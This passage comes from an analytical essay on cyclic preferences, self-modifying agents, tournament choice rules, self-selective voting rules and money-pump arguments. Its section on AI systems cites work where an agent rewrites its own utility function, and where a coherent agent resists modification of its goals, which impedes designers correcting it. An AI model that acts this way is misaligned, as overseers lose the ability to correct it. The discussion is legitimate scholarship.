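Suppose U goes by alphabetical order and so would choose A. U and R(A) then lead to the same project, and the agent has no reason to prefer either. But if modification has any drawback, R(A) becomes a soured copy of U, since it leads to the same project with that drawback added. If the drawback is too small to affect the other preferences, the four successors form Menu 1, with U replacing A, R(A) replacing A−, R(B) replacing B, and R(C) replacing C.

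The top cycle includes R(A), so an agent using it may pay to remove its cycle and then do what it would have done anyway. The uncovered set excludes R(A) and includes the other three options. An agent using it may stay as it is or pay for a repair, but only if the repair changes which project it chooses.

Now suppose U would draw lots, giving each project a probability of 1/3. The agent's preferences between projects don't determine how it should compare this lottery with a certain outcome. One method is to ask which successor is more likely to produce the result the agent prefers, with any random draws made independently. Compared with R(A), U is equally likely to produce the same project, a worse one (B), or a better one (C). By this method, U therefore ties with R(A), and it ties with each of the other repairs for the same reason.

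This changes the problem, because no option now beats U. The Maximization Rule, which forbids all three projects, permits the agent to stay unchanged and forbids every repair. Gustafsson's Uncovered-Choice Rule still permits all four successors, because U doesn't beat any of the repairs. Fishburn's version of covering, under which an option can cover one that it ties with, permits only U.

If repairs cost anything, U beats each of them by 2/3 to 1/3, since the agent now also prefers U's result when both lead to the same project. A penny can make this much difference because the method counts how often the agent prefers one result to another and ignores by how much. To account for the strength of its preferences, an agent needs more information than its pairwise preferences contain.

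If the agent can't predict how U would choose, it can't compare U with the repairs. The top cycle and the Schwartz set then both include all four options.

### Choosing a choice rule

Successors could also have the same preferences and differ only in their choice rule. Suppose two successors will both face four outcomes with the preferences of Menu 1. One uses the top cycle and draws at random from A, A−, B and C. The other uses the uncovered set and draws at random from A, B and C. If the draws are independent, there are twelve equally likely combinations. The table shows which successor's result the agent prefers in each.

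| Uncovered-set user gets | Top-cycle user gets A | Gets A− | Gets B | Gets C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Same | Uncovered set | Uncovered set | Top cycle |
| **B** | Top cycle | Top cycle | Same | Uncovered set |
| **C** | Uncovered set | Uncovered set | Top cycle | Same |

The agent prefers the uncovered-set user's result in five cases and the top-cycle user's in four, so the uncovered set has a net advantage of 1/12. The advantage is small because the top-cycle user gets A− only a quarter of the time, and A− still beats B.

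This result assumes that the agent compares two lotteries by how often it would prefer one's result to the other's when the results are drawn independently. The independence assumption matters. In every state, the agent prefers the result of one of Baumann's gambles to the result of another, but the gambles would rank equally if their results were drawn independently.

A better argument for the uncovered set doesn't depend on this assumption. A successor that uses the uncovered set can draw from the options it accepts in any way, so it could copy the draw of a successor that uses the top cycle, but take A whenever that draw gives A−. The two would then get the same option with probability 3/4, and otherwise the first would get A and the second would get A−. The same method works on every menu, because every option that the uncovered set rejects is covered by one that it accepts.

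The top cycle therefore fails by its own standard. If an agent that currently uses the top cycle has to choose between these two successors, the rule selects the uncovered-set user, because on a menu of two it selects whichever option beats the other.

The uncovered set can fail the same test. On Menu 2, it accepts A, B, C and D, while the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set accept only A, B and C. If each successor draws independently, with equal probability, from the options its rule accepts, a successor using either smaller set has a net advantage of 1/12 over one using the uncovered set and 2/15 over one using the top cycle. A successor using Copeland's rule, which always takes C, does exactly as well as one that draws from A, B and C.

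If the agent compares rules in this way, a successor that draws from the bipartisan set using the equilibrium probabilities never loses to another on any tournament. But this is hardly independent support for the bipartisan set, because the comparison uses the same payoffs as the game that defines that set.

The successor also has to use the right probabilities. If three near-copies of A that form their own cycle replace A in the three-way cycle, an equal draw from the five options gives a version of A three times in five, instead of one time in three. A successor that always took C would beat the equal draw three times in five and lose to it only one time in five, when the draw gave B.

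### Rules that select themselves

Economists have studied a similar test for societies that vote on how to vote. *Self-selective social choice functions verify arrow and gibbard-satterthwaite theorems* (Koray 2000) calls a rule self-selective if a society using it to choose among rules would choose that same rule. A later article, *Self-selective social choice functions*, says that a rule that fails this test "rejects itself according to its own rationale".

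Familiar voting rules can fail this test. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman (2025), in *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules*, give an example in which three voters rank four options x, y, z, w and two rank them y, z, w, x. Plurality voting, which counts first places, chooses x. The Borda count, which gives four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, chooses y by 17 points to 14. If these voters choose between the two voting rules, three prefer plurality because it gives them x. With only two options, the Borda count always picks the one most voters prefer, so it chooses plurality over itself. They also give an example where plurality chooses the Borda count.

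Koray proved a theorem about rules that always choose exactly one option, ignore the options' names, and choose any option that every voter ranks first. If such a rule selects itself over every finite set of rivals that also ignore names, whatever the voters' preferences, it must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their first choice. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman proved that this holds even if the rule only has to select itself over one rival at a time.

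Their proof shows why the test is so demanding. Suppose a rule chooses x. For any other option y, some rival rule would choose y. Voters care only about the outcome, so a vote between the two rules is a vote between x and y. To select itself, the rule must therefore choose x from {x, y} for every other option y. If the rule decides pairs by majority, x must beat every other option, and when the preferences form a cycle, no option does. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman also show that if voters' preferences always produce an option that beats every other, the rule that chooses it is the only one that passes the test and treats all voters alike.

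An agent that chooses A from the three-way cycle faces the same problem, because it would rather be R(C). When an agent's preferences come from several criteria, as in May's example, the voters in this theorem can stand for those criteria. A dictatorship then corresponds to an agent that lets one criterion decide everything, as each of the three repairs in effect does. The agent presumably had a reason to care about looks and wealth as well as intelligence, although ignoring a criterion isn't unfair to it in the way that a dictator is unfair to other voters.

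Koray's theorem also requires a single winner, and this assumption carries over less well. A tournament rule accepts all three options from a three-way cycle, so the theorem doesn't apply to tournament rules. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) proposes a similar test for rules that choose by lottery. Among those that satisfy four standard democratic conditions, including treating voters alike, the only one that passes picks a voter at random and lets that voter decide.

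An agent could use this method by picking one of its criteria at random and choosing the option that criterion ranks first. In May's example, that gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, the same as drawing lots. But the three criteria that generated Menu 2 rank C, B and D first, respectively, so the agent would choose D a third of the time and never choose A. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set both accept A and reject D.

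Koray's test also includes rivals that an agent may not be able to become. *Self-selective social choice functions* weakens the test by excluding inefficient rules from the comparison, which allows some rules other than dictatorships to pass. This change doesn't help in the three-way cycle, because each project comes first on one criterion, so none is inefficient. But if the agent had no way to become R(C), the only rival left for R(A) would be R(B), which R(A) beats.

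#### Giving the existing rule an advantage

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) uses a weaker test, in which a rule only has to survive attempts to replace it. In the paper's model, a proposal passes if at least *s* voters support it. The rule is self-stable if there is no other threshold that at least *s* voters prefer to *s*.

California's rules for school bonds were a real example of an unstable arrangement. Bonds needed a two-thirds majority, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. In 2000, 53.4 percent voted to lower it to 55 percent. That share would not have been enough to pass a bond under either the old requirement or the new one.

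For some societies, no single threshold is self-stable. But Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable arrangement always exists if a society can use one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. An agent could similarly make ordinary choices by a majority of criteria but modify itself only when every criterion favors the change. In May's example, switching from one repair to another is always worse on at least one criterion, so an agent that had already become R(A) would stay R(A).

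This stops the agent from cycling, but where it ends up depends on where it starts. Barberà and Jackson say that their theory explains which constitutions can survive, not which are better, whereas an agent choosing a successor wants to know which is better.

Each voter in their model also wants the rule most likely to put them on the winning side, without yet knowing whether they will support or oppose a future proposal. An agent's criteria, such as memory, are not participants trying to win. The agent can consider all its criteria together and ask which rule would give the best results overall.

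In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025) drops the requirement that a rule treat all voters alike. This suits an agent better, because an agent has no duty to be fair to its criteria. In one version, each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, and indifferent voters may vote either way on replacing the rule. Gafni considers rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous vote always decides the outcome. Among these rules, only a dictatorship is certain to survive a vote on replacing it.

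The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If voters share some belief about future proposals, and indifferent voters always vote to keep the existing rule, Gafni finds that every reasonable rule is stable under at least one such belief. Stability under all such beliefs is much harder to achieve. Among rules that give voters different weights, it is possible only if no proposal ever needs more than two supporters.

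Gafni's voters still want to win, though, so the results suggest that one part of an agent might take over if its parts compete for control, but they don't give an agent that weighs its criteria together a reason to let that happen.

### Would an AI system remove its own cycles?

Writers on AI have mostly asked whether an agent would remove a cycle, and less often which repair it would choose. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign higher numbers to better outcomes. No utility function can represent a cycle, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If Omohundro is right, such a system would have to remove its cycles.

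Cyclic preferences make a system vulnerable. In a talk on the paper, which Self-Aware Systems posted in 2009 as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro calls a circular preference the simplest form of vulnerability. He counts a system as exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return.

The expected utility theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, one of which rules out cycles, the agent acts as if it were maximising a utility function. The talk also presents the theorem as showing that an agent that violates the conditions will lose something, but that takes a separate argument about the trades the agent would accept.

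It is also unclear what a cyclic agent's own values imply about its losses. Suppose it has B, pays a penny to swap it for A, then swaps A for C and C for B. It has lost a penny for nothing, but every swap was an improvement by its own values. The agent could avoid this conflict by removing the cycle or by ceasing to care about the penny, but its preferences alone don't determine which it should change.

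In a single choice, a cyclic agent that judges successors by what they would choose has no reason to value coherence for its own sake. It would value R(C) and a successor that kept the cycle but used a tie-break to choose C equally. The case for a repair therefore has to come from other choices, such as the series of trades that money-pump arguments describe.

Even if an agent removes its cycle, we can't tell from Omohundro's argument what it will want afterwards. Three copies of the same agent could become R(A), R(B) and R(C), each with a coherent utility function but a different favourite project.

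*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal account of when an agent will keep its goals. At each step in its model, an agent chooses an action and either its next policy or its next utility function. The paper distinguishes three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions to follow | What happens |
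|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility functions | Its current or future policy | It has an incentive to change its goals to something easier |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | It doesn't mind modifications and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | Its future policy | It makes only modifications that are harmless by its original goals |

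One example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug allowing it to rewrite its own utility function. The hedonistic agent rewrites the function to give every situation the maximum score, and then has no reason to play well. The realistic agent sees that this change would make it win fewer games, so it leaves its utility function alone.

The model assumes that the agent starts with a utility function, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences. But we can still apply both ways of judging the future to the three repairs. A realistic agent would judge each repair by the agent's current preferences, which is how the cycle came back. The proof about realistic agents doesn't apply here, because it relies on a policy with the highest value and the cyclic agent has no such policy. A hedonistic agent would judge each repair by that repair's own preferences. Each repair gets its favourite project,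 so the hedonistic approach fails to choose between them for the same reason as self-endorsement.

The theorem does apply after a repair. A utility function can represent R(A)'s ranking, so a realistic R(A) will make only modifications that still lead it to choose A. R(B) and R(C) would protect their own favourites in the same way. Everitt and colleagues count this resistance to change as a drawback when designers want to correct a wrong utility function they have given an agent. It is also a drawback for an agent that chooses its repair by coin toss, because the result could be permanent.

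An agent that leaves its cycle in place can still choose any of the three repairs later, whereas R(A) would refuse to become R(B) or R(C). So if the agent expects to learn more about which of its preferences is mistaken, it has a reason to wait, as long as the cycle doesn't harm it too much in the meantime.

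## Repeated self-modification and exploitation

If an agent keeps its cyclic preferences, how much they harm it depends on what it can still change later. Suppose the agent is currently A. Successors B and C differ from it in temperament, but all three have the same preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and the same power to modify themselves again. A− is a copy of A that lost a little memory during modification. The pairwise preferences are those of Menu 1, so the uncovered set contains A, B and C but not A−.

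### The standard money pump

In the standard money pump, which Gustafsson analyses, the agent gets up to three offers, and refusing any of them ends the series.

| Step | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Becomes C | Stays A |
| 2 | Becomes B | Stays C |
| 3 | Becomes A− | Stays B |

An agent that treats every choice as its last accepts all three offers, because C beats A, B beats C, and A− beats B. It ends up as A−, although it could have stayed A by refusing the first offer.

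Planning with the Uncovered-Choice Rule doesn't prevent this. At the start the agent can end up as A, A−, B or C, and the rule rejects A− only because A covers it. Suppose the agent plans to become B and accepts two offers. At the third step only B and A− remain, so A no longer covers A−, and the rule selects A−.

A− becomes acceptable one step earlier. After the first trade, the agent can still end up as C, B or A−, which form a three-way cycle, so all three are acceptable under the rule. An agent that chose uniformly at random among the acceptable results at every step would end up as A− with probability 4/9, as A with probability 1/3 and as C with probability 2/9.

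Switching to another tournament rule makes no difference. Every rule from the top cycle to Copeland's accepts all members of a three-way cycle and chooses A− over B. The guarantee against choosing a worse copy of an option holds only while the original is available.

### Looking ahead

The standard pump has a well-known weakness. If the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, it may lose only because the exploiter knew more. If it does know, it can use backward induction, reasoning back from the last choice. At step 3 it would take A−. At step 2 it is therefore effectively choosing between C and A−, so it would stay C. At step 1 it is choosing between C and A, so it becomes C and stops there without any loss.

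Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a series of offers that exploits even an agent that reasons this way. The exploiter makes one offer in each of three rounds, repeating any offer the agent refuses. The result depends only on how many offers the agent accepts: none leaves it as A, one makes it C, two make it B, and three make it A−. The agent prefers each of these results to the one before it, so it accepts whatever is offered in the last round. In the second round, it knows it will accept the last offer whatever it does now, so accepting now just adds one more trade, which it prefers. The same is true in the first round, so it accepts all three offers.

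Refusing no longer protects the agent, because the exploiter comes back. Rabinowicz proves that refusing also fails with longer cycles and more rounds. It fails even if the agent has a good way of choosing from the whole cycle, because the exploiter offers only two options at a time.

So the pump needs a persistent exploiter, but that doesn't necessarily make it a rare danger for a self-modifying agent. The agent can supply much of the persistence itself, because a modification it declines today is usually still available tomorrow.

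Another objection to the repeated pump is that its reasoning assumes the agent would keep choosing rationally, and trust itself to do so, even after making an irrational choice. An agent that has just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption with the Upfront Money Pump, in which accepting an offer ends the series.

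| Step | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Becomes A− | Stays A and gets the second offer |
| 2 | Becomes B | Stays A and gets the third offer |
| 3 | Becomes C | Stays A |

At step 3 the agent would become C. At step 2 it is therefore choosing between B and C, and would become B. At step 1 it is therefore choosing between A− and B, so it becomes A−. It has paid to remain what it already was, though it could have refused all three offers for free.

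This argument requires only that the agent trust itself after rational choices. Suppose that refusing the first two offers were rational. The agent would then trust itself to become C at step 3, but that would make refusing B at step 2 irrational, because B beats C. So if refusing the first offer is rational, the agent must then become B. But A− beats B, so refusing the first offer is irrational.

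The loss can be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that if the agent will always pay one cent more for the option it prefers, a longer series of the same kind makes it pay more than a million dollars at the first step.

A cycle can also leave the agent worse off when nobody is trying to exploit it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an earlier example in which the agent can exchange A for B, B for C, and C for A+, an improved version of A, and can stop at any point. The agent still prefers C to A+, so it would stop at C if it got that far. It prefers B to C, so it would stop at B before that, and it prefers A to B, so it never starts. Likewise, an agent with preferences like these would not modify itself if it could reach an improved version only by passing through two intermediate ones.

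### Self-regulation

The agent might do better if it kept its original options in mind. Gustafsson discusses such a policy, called self-regulation, and credits it to Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016). The agent considers every outcome it could end up with and works out which ones it would accept in a single choice among them all. It then avoids, if it can, any move that might lead to an outcome it would not accept in that choice.

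In the Upfront Money Pump, the uncovered set of the full menu excludes A−, so a self-regulating agent refuses the first offer and avoids paying for something it could have kept for free. It would accept any of the remaining outcomes in a single choice, so it can become B at the second step.

The choice rule matters here. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set also exclude A−, so they would work equally well. The top cycle includes A−, so a self-regulating agent that used it would have no reason to refuse the first offer.

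Gustafsson's main answer is that self-regulation doesn't affect the argument for accepting A−. The agent can foresee that it will become B if it refuses, and it prefers A− to B. Refusing therefore means knowingly choosing the result it likes less.

In Gustafsson's account of the debate, Ahmed replies that even if this shows that the agent is irrational, it still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson calls the reply irrelevant because the argument is about whether cyclic preferences are rational. But the reply is relevant to an agent that already has cyclic preferences and wants to know whether it will lose by keeping them. Ahmed also suggests that the agent should take into account what it would do later and choose an option whose result it would accept from the full menu. Gustafsson objects that this is basically self-regulation again, so it can't be used to defend self-regulation.

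Someone trying to exploit a self-regulating agent could make every route lead to a result the agent would reject. John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump does this by using worse versions of the three options, written A−, B− and C−. The agent first chooses which of three pairs to keep open: A− and B, B− and C, or C− and A. It prefers the first option in each pair, so it always ends up with a worse version of something it could have had.

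Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't count this as exploitation. An agent that starts as A may end up as C−, which it prefers to A, and it isn't clear that anyone profits. For an agent choosing its successor, though, the waste may matter even if no one profits.

Gustafsson's second answer is a pump meant to remove this doubt about who profits. The agent starts with a lottery, G, that gives it an equal chance of becoming A, B or C. Before the draw, it can exchange G for G−, which gives soured versions of the same three successors. If it refuses, then after the draw it can exchange the successor it drew for one that the exploiter has soured twice. H is the lottery it gets if it always makes this later exchange.

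| | First case | Second case | Third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G** | A | B | C |
| **G−** | A− | B− | C− |
| **H** | C−− | A−− | B−− |

If the souring is slight enough, C−− still beats A, A−− still beats B, and B−− still beats C. The agent would then make the later exchange in every case, so refusing G− amounts to choosing H. G− and H give versions of A, B and C with the same chances, but those in H are worse, so Gustafsson holds that the agent must prefer G− to H, and G to both. The Uncovered-Choice Rule therefore rejects both G− and H, assuming that G also beats any other available plan that either of them beats. This is plausible because both are in effect soured copies of G. Self-regulation forbids rejected results only when the agent can avoid them, and here it can't. So the agent takes G− and ends up with a soured version of the lottery it started with.

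This works only if the agent compares lotteries by the chances they give to each result. If it compares them case by case, as in Baumann's example of the three gambles, it prefers H to G in every case, because it prefers C−− to A, A−− to B, and B−− to C. Such an agent would refuse the first offer and end up with something it preferred to what G had given it. Gustafsson holds that rationality requires comparison by chances, and points out that an agent which also compares case by case would have to prefer both G to H and H to G, which is a problem for cyclic preferences separate from exploitation.

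### Remembering what was given up

All these pumps assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout and that a small enough payment doesn't reverse them. To conclude that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson also assumes that knowingly paying an exploiter for what one could keep for free is irrational, and again relies on the premise that one possible case is enough. The most disputed assumption, which Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, not on options it gave up earlier.

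People on the forum LessWrong have questioned this assumption. A comment in *A confusion about preference orderings* notes that the argument needs preferences coarse enough that past trades don't affect what the agent wants now. A reply in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* says that an agent could care about whole histories instead of where it ends up. Such an agent would still be trying to achieve something in the world, but we could learn much less about it from money pumps.

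Whether memory protects the agent depends on how the agent uses it. If the agent never takes a soured copy of something it has already given up, it escapes the standard pump, because it refuses A− at step 3 and stays B. This rule doesn't stop the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent pays at the first step, before it has given anything up.

A broader policy is never to take anything the agent likes less than an option it has already turned down. This stops the Upfront Money Pump. If the agent refuses A−, it must also refuse B, which is worse than A−, and then C, which is worse than B. It therefore stays A, and because it can foresee this, it has good reason to refuse A−. But with cyclic preferences the policy can forbid every available option. Suppose the agent trades A for C, refuses B because B is worse than A, and is then offered the chance to become A−. The policy forbids staying C, which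 is worse than the B it turned down, and also forbids becoming A−, which is worse than the A it gave up.

Gustafsson argues that a lost option shouldn't matter. At step 3 of the standard pump, the agent can't get A back for free. Its lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost, so it has no good reason to choose B when it prefers A−. Gustafsson extends this to the Upfront Money Pump: the agent can predict at the first step that it won't keep A, so it should already count A as lost.

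That extension is less convincing. The agent expects to lose A only because it expects to ignore its earlier choices. If it followed the broader memory policy, it would keep A. The sunk-cost objection gives the agent a reason to abandon the policy at a later step, but it doesn't show that the agent would have been better off without the policy from the start.

Rabinowicz considers resolute choice, a policy Edward McClennen defends, as a more general way to take the past into account. The agent selects an acceptable result from the full menu, plans how to reach it, and follows the plan even if it would otherwise prefer to deviate. In the standard pump, a resolute agent that uses the uncovered set would end up as A, B or C, while one that uses the top cycle could resolve to become A−.

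Rabinowicz thinks this kind of self-control is desirable but not rationally required, so he denies that being exploitable proves an agent irrational. He compares the agent at different times to a couple who share their money but decide separately. Suppose the wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. An exploiter can trade them from X to Y to Z and back to X, even though neither has cyclic preferences. We wouldn't call either of them irrational for failing to control the other.

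But the couple disagree, whereas the agent in a money pump has the same preferences at every step. Gustafsson argues that stages of one agent with the same preferences should be able to avoid a loss that all of them dislike. The comparison with the couple fits self-modification better when successors have different aims. Even then, an agent that designs its successor has much more control over it than a wife has over her husband. (The paper that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz wrote together leaves open whether exploitation shows irrationality.)

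### Changes the agent cannot undo

Defenders of resolute choice have to explain how the agent will keep to its plan. Gustafsson considers, among other explanations, that the agent changes its preferences so that it wants to follow the plan, or that it makes itself unable to do anything else. Gustafsson doubts that simply adopting a plan can take away a person's ability to depart from it. But both changes are ordinary modifications for a self-modifying agent, which could become R(A), the repaired successor that ranks A above B and B above C, or a locked version of A that keeps the cycle but can't modify itself again.

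Either change would end the series. R(A) would refuse every offer because it prefers A to B, C and A−. The locked version might still prefer C to A, but it couldn't act on that preference. A successor that keeps both the cycle and the power to modify itself could still accept the next offer, whatever rule it used to choose its current form.

Gustafsson has two replies. The first is that if the agent has to abandon its cyclic preferences to be safe, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. This reply applies to R(A) but not to the locked version, which keeps the cyclic preferences. The second reply, which applies to both, is that changing or binding oneself is an extra option, so it belongs among the choices at the first step. The person designing the pump can then make that option so expensive that the agent won't take it, and the agent faces the original pump again.

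An argument about rationality needs only one possible case of exploitation, but an agent worried about its actual losses would want to know what locking itself costs in practice. In the Upfront Money Pump, A− already works like a locked version of A, because accepting it ends the offers. The agent would rather lock itself if that cost less than the exploiter charges, so the exploiter can't charge more than the lock would cost. If the lock is free, the agent stays A and pays nothing.

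Saving a copy of A can also help if the agent can restore it without losing anything it cares about. At step 3 of the standard pump, its options are then A, A− and B. A beats both of the others, so every rule from the top cycle to Copeland's selects only A. But the agent still prefers C to A, so if it can keep modifying itself, it may go round the cycle again. The agent loses nothing by this unless restoring A uses up time, money or memory that it cares about. In that case it ends up with A− instead of A, so the pump works even without an exploiter.

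A lock prevents this too, but it also stops the agent from correcting a mistake. The timing of the lock matters. If the agent first lists everything it could become, including successors several modifications away, it can use the uncovered set to exclude soured copies and then lock itself into one of the remaining options. If it waits until it has traded A for C and C for B, a lock will stop it from becoming A− but will leave it as B, which it likes less than A−.

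## How many successors each rule leaves

On Menu 2, Copeland's rule leaves one successor and the top cycle leaves all five. The gap can be much wider on longer menus. A rule that leaves nearly every successor hardly helps the agent choose.

If one successor beats all the others, every rule from the top cycle to Copeland's accepts that successor alone. Otherwise the top cycle, the uncovered set and the bipartisan set each accept at least three. The top cycle can't have exactly two members, because both would beat every successor outside the set, and whichever of them beat the other would then beat all the others. Miller's proof, given earlier, shows that the uncovered set also has at least three members.

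The bipartisan set always has an odd number of members, a result that Scott and Fey (2010), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, credit to Laffond and colleagues. To see why, we can write the equilibrium probabilities as whole-number weights with no common factor. Each member has an average payoff of 0, so the members it beats have the same total weight as the members that beat it. This makes the total weight minus the member's own weight even, so each weight is odd if the total is odd and even if the total is even. The weights can't all be even, because they would share the factor 2. Every weight is therefore odd, and so is the total, which is possible only if the number of members is odd. The set has one member only if that successor beats all the others, and otherwise it has at least three.

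The minimal covering set contains the bipartisan set, so it is at least as large. An agent with a cycle at the top of its preferences will therefore never get a single successor from any of these four rules, and needs another way to make the final choice, such as drawing lots.

### Two long menus with few survivors

Suppose an agent ranks 100 successors from 1 (best) to 100 (worst), except that 100 beats 1. This is Moulin's earlier example with 100 successors instead of ten. The top cycle leaves all 100, while the uncovered set leaves only 1, 2 and 100. The bipartisan set leaves the same three, because the equilibrium gives each a probability of 1/3. Of these three, every other successor beats only 100 and loses to 1 and 2.

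Without the reversal, each rule would accept only successor 1. With that one comparison out of 4,950 reversed, the top cycle accepts all 100 successors, and each of the other two rules accepts three.

Most single reversals still leave one successor that beats all the others. If the reversed pair doesn't include successor 1, it is still successor 1. If successor 2 now beats successor 1, it is successor 2. Only the 98 reversals in which successor 1 loses to a successor ranked third or lower, about 2 percent of those possible, create a cycle at the top. When successor 1 loses to successor 40, for example, the top cycle contains the first 40 successors, while the uncovered set and the bipartisan set contain only 1, 2 and 40.

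Copeland's rule can go below three. On the menu where 100 beats 1, it accepts successors 1 and 2, which have 98 wins each.

Suppose the agent has made 100 versions each of A, B and C. It strictly ranks the versions within each family, perhaps because each is a little more soured than the one before. Every version of A beats every version of B, every version of B beats every version of C, and every version of C beats every version of A. The top cycle accepts all 300, because even the worst version in a family indirectly beats the best one through versions from the other two families.

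Because the other two rules are composition-consistent and the families form a three-way cycle, each rule accepts only the best version from each family. This leaves three of the 300 successors, and it would still leave three if each family had a thousand versions.

This result depends on the ranking within the families. Suppose instead that each family has 99 versions arranged in a circle, with each version beating the next 49. Every version then has as many wins as losses within its family, and the uncovered set and the bipartisan set both include all 297 successors. We can therefore infer very little about how many successors a rule will leave from the length of the menu alone.

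### Menus with random preferences

A standard way to study how many successors each rule usually leaves is to settle each comparison by tossing a fair coin, which makes every possible tournament equally likely. Agents presumably don't form preferences this way, but the method gives a benchmark for comparing the rules.

Four successors can be paired in six ways, so there are 64 possible patterns of preference. In 32 of these, one successor beats all the others. In another eight, three successors form a cycle and the fourth loses to all of them. In the remaining 24, the top cycle contains all four successors. These 24 all match Menu 1 except for the successors' names, so the uncovered set and the bipartisan set each exclude one successor. On random menus of four, those two rules therefore leave one successor half the time and three the other half.

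The same method works for longer menus. We count the patterns that have each possible smaller top cycle and subtract them from the total.

| Successors | Chance that one beats all the others | Chance that the top cycle accepts all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 24/64 = 37.5% |
| 5 | 31% | 544/1,024 = 53% |
| 6 | 19% | 22,320/32,768 = 68% |
| 7 | 11% | 1,677,488/2,097,152 = 80% |
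| 8 | 6% | 236,522,496/268,435,456 = 88% |

With 20 successors, the top cycle rules out at least one of them in only about 1 in 13,000 menus. In nearly all of those menus, one successor beats all the others or loses to all of them.

The uncovered set takes longer to lose its grip. For X to cover Y, X must beat Y, which has probability 1/2. For each other successor Z, it must also not happen that Y beats Z while Z beats X. That combination has probability 1/4, so X avoids it with probability 3/4. There are *n* − 2 other successors and *n*(*n* − 1) ways to choose X and Y in order, so the expected number of pairs in which one successor covers another is

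*n*(*n* − 1)/2 · (3/4)^(*n* − 2).

| Successors | Expected number of covering pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.0012 |

A rejected successor must appear in at least one of these pairs as the covered option, so the average number of rejections can't exceed the number in the table. With 30 successors, the chance that the uncovered set rejects any of them is at most 14 percent. With 50, it is at most about one in 800.

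The figure for 16 fits an old classroom experiment. *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2021) quotes the mathematician Stephen Maurer, who studied pecking orders among chickens and called an uncovered chicken a king. One of his students had a computer count the kings in 100 random flocks of 16. Every flock had at least eight, and most had 14, 15 or 16. Maurer wrote that he was shocked by how often every chicken was a king.

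Fey's *Choosing from a Large Tournament* proves that smaller sets can have the same problem. As random menus get longer, the probability that the Banks set contains every successor approaches 1. A successor X is in the Banks set if it beats every member of some group that the agent can rank without a cycle, and no successor beats both X and the whole group. On a long random menu, X beats about half of the other successors, and Fey shows that these include many separate groups that the agent can rank without a cycle. For any one group, some successor may beat both X and the whole group, but there are so many groups that this almost never happens for all of them. The Banks set is part of the uncovered set, so when the Banks set contains every successor, the uncovered set does too, and applying the uncovered set rule repeatedly removes nothing.

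Fey also extends the result to any rule that satisfies γ, ignores the options' names and chooses a clear winner when there is one. By Moulin's theorem, such a rule accepts every option in the uncovered set. An agent that insists on γ can therefore expect any such tournament rule to eliminate almost no options from a long random menu.

Giving up γ doesn't guarantee any help either. Scott and Fey prove that the minimal covering set also contains every successor on almost all long random menus. Their proof shows that a covering set on a random menu has to be fairly large. Suppose, for example, that ten members of a group together beat all its other members, but no ten successors beat everything else on the full menu. Then some outsider beats all ten. It reaches every other member of the group through one of those ten, so no member covers it and the group isn't a covering set. But a large group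 is very unlikely to cover every outsider. The theorem is about menus that grow without limit, so an agent with 20 successors can't use it to predict how many will remain.

The bipartisan set leaves far fewer successors. Scott and Fey report a formula that Fisher and Reeves proved in 1995. On a random menu of *n* successors, the probability that the set has exactly *k* members is C(*n*, *k*)/2^(*n* − 1) if *k* is odd and 0 if *k* is even, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The size of the set therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads when you toss a fair coin for each successor and start again whenever that number is even. With ten successors, the set has five members 49 percent of the time, three or seven 23 percent of the time each, and one or nine 2 percent of the time each. With 100, it has between 41 and 59 members about 95 percent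 of the time.

| Menu | Top cycle | Uncovered set | Bipartisan set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of 100, with the last beating the first | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Three ranked families of 100 | 300 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 successors with random preferences | Almost certainly 100 | Almost certainly 100 | About 50 |

Rejecting half the menu is still only a modest reduction. Narrowing a thousand successors to one takes about ten halvings, and on a random menu the bipartisan set achieves only one of them. The agent has to make the other nine by drawing lots or some other method.

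### Why a stable rule can't reject more than half on average

Brandt and colleagues prove that no stable tournament rule can do better than this. For any successor *a* on a menu, reversing every comparison that involves *a*, and no others, gives a second menu. They show that a stable rule must accept *a* on at least one of the two menus.

To prove this, suppose a stable rule rejects *a* both times. Make two copies of the rest of the menu, X and Y. Divide X into X₁, which contains the copies of everything that beats *a* on the original menu, and X₂, which contains the copies of everything that *a* beats. Divide Y into Y₁ and Y₂ in the same way. Then put all the successors on one menu and set the comparisons between the copies as follows:

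X₁ ≻ Y₂ ≻ X₂ ≻ Y₁ ≻ X₁.

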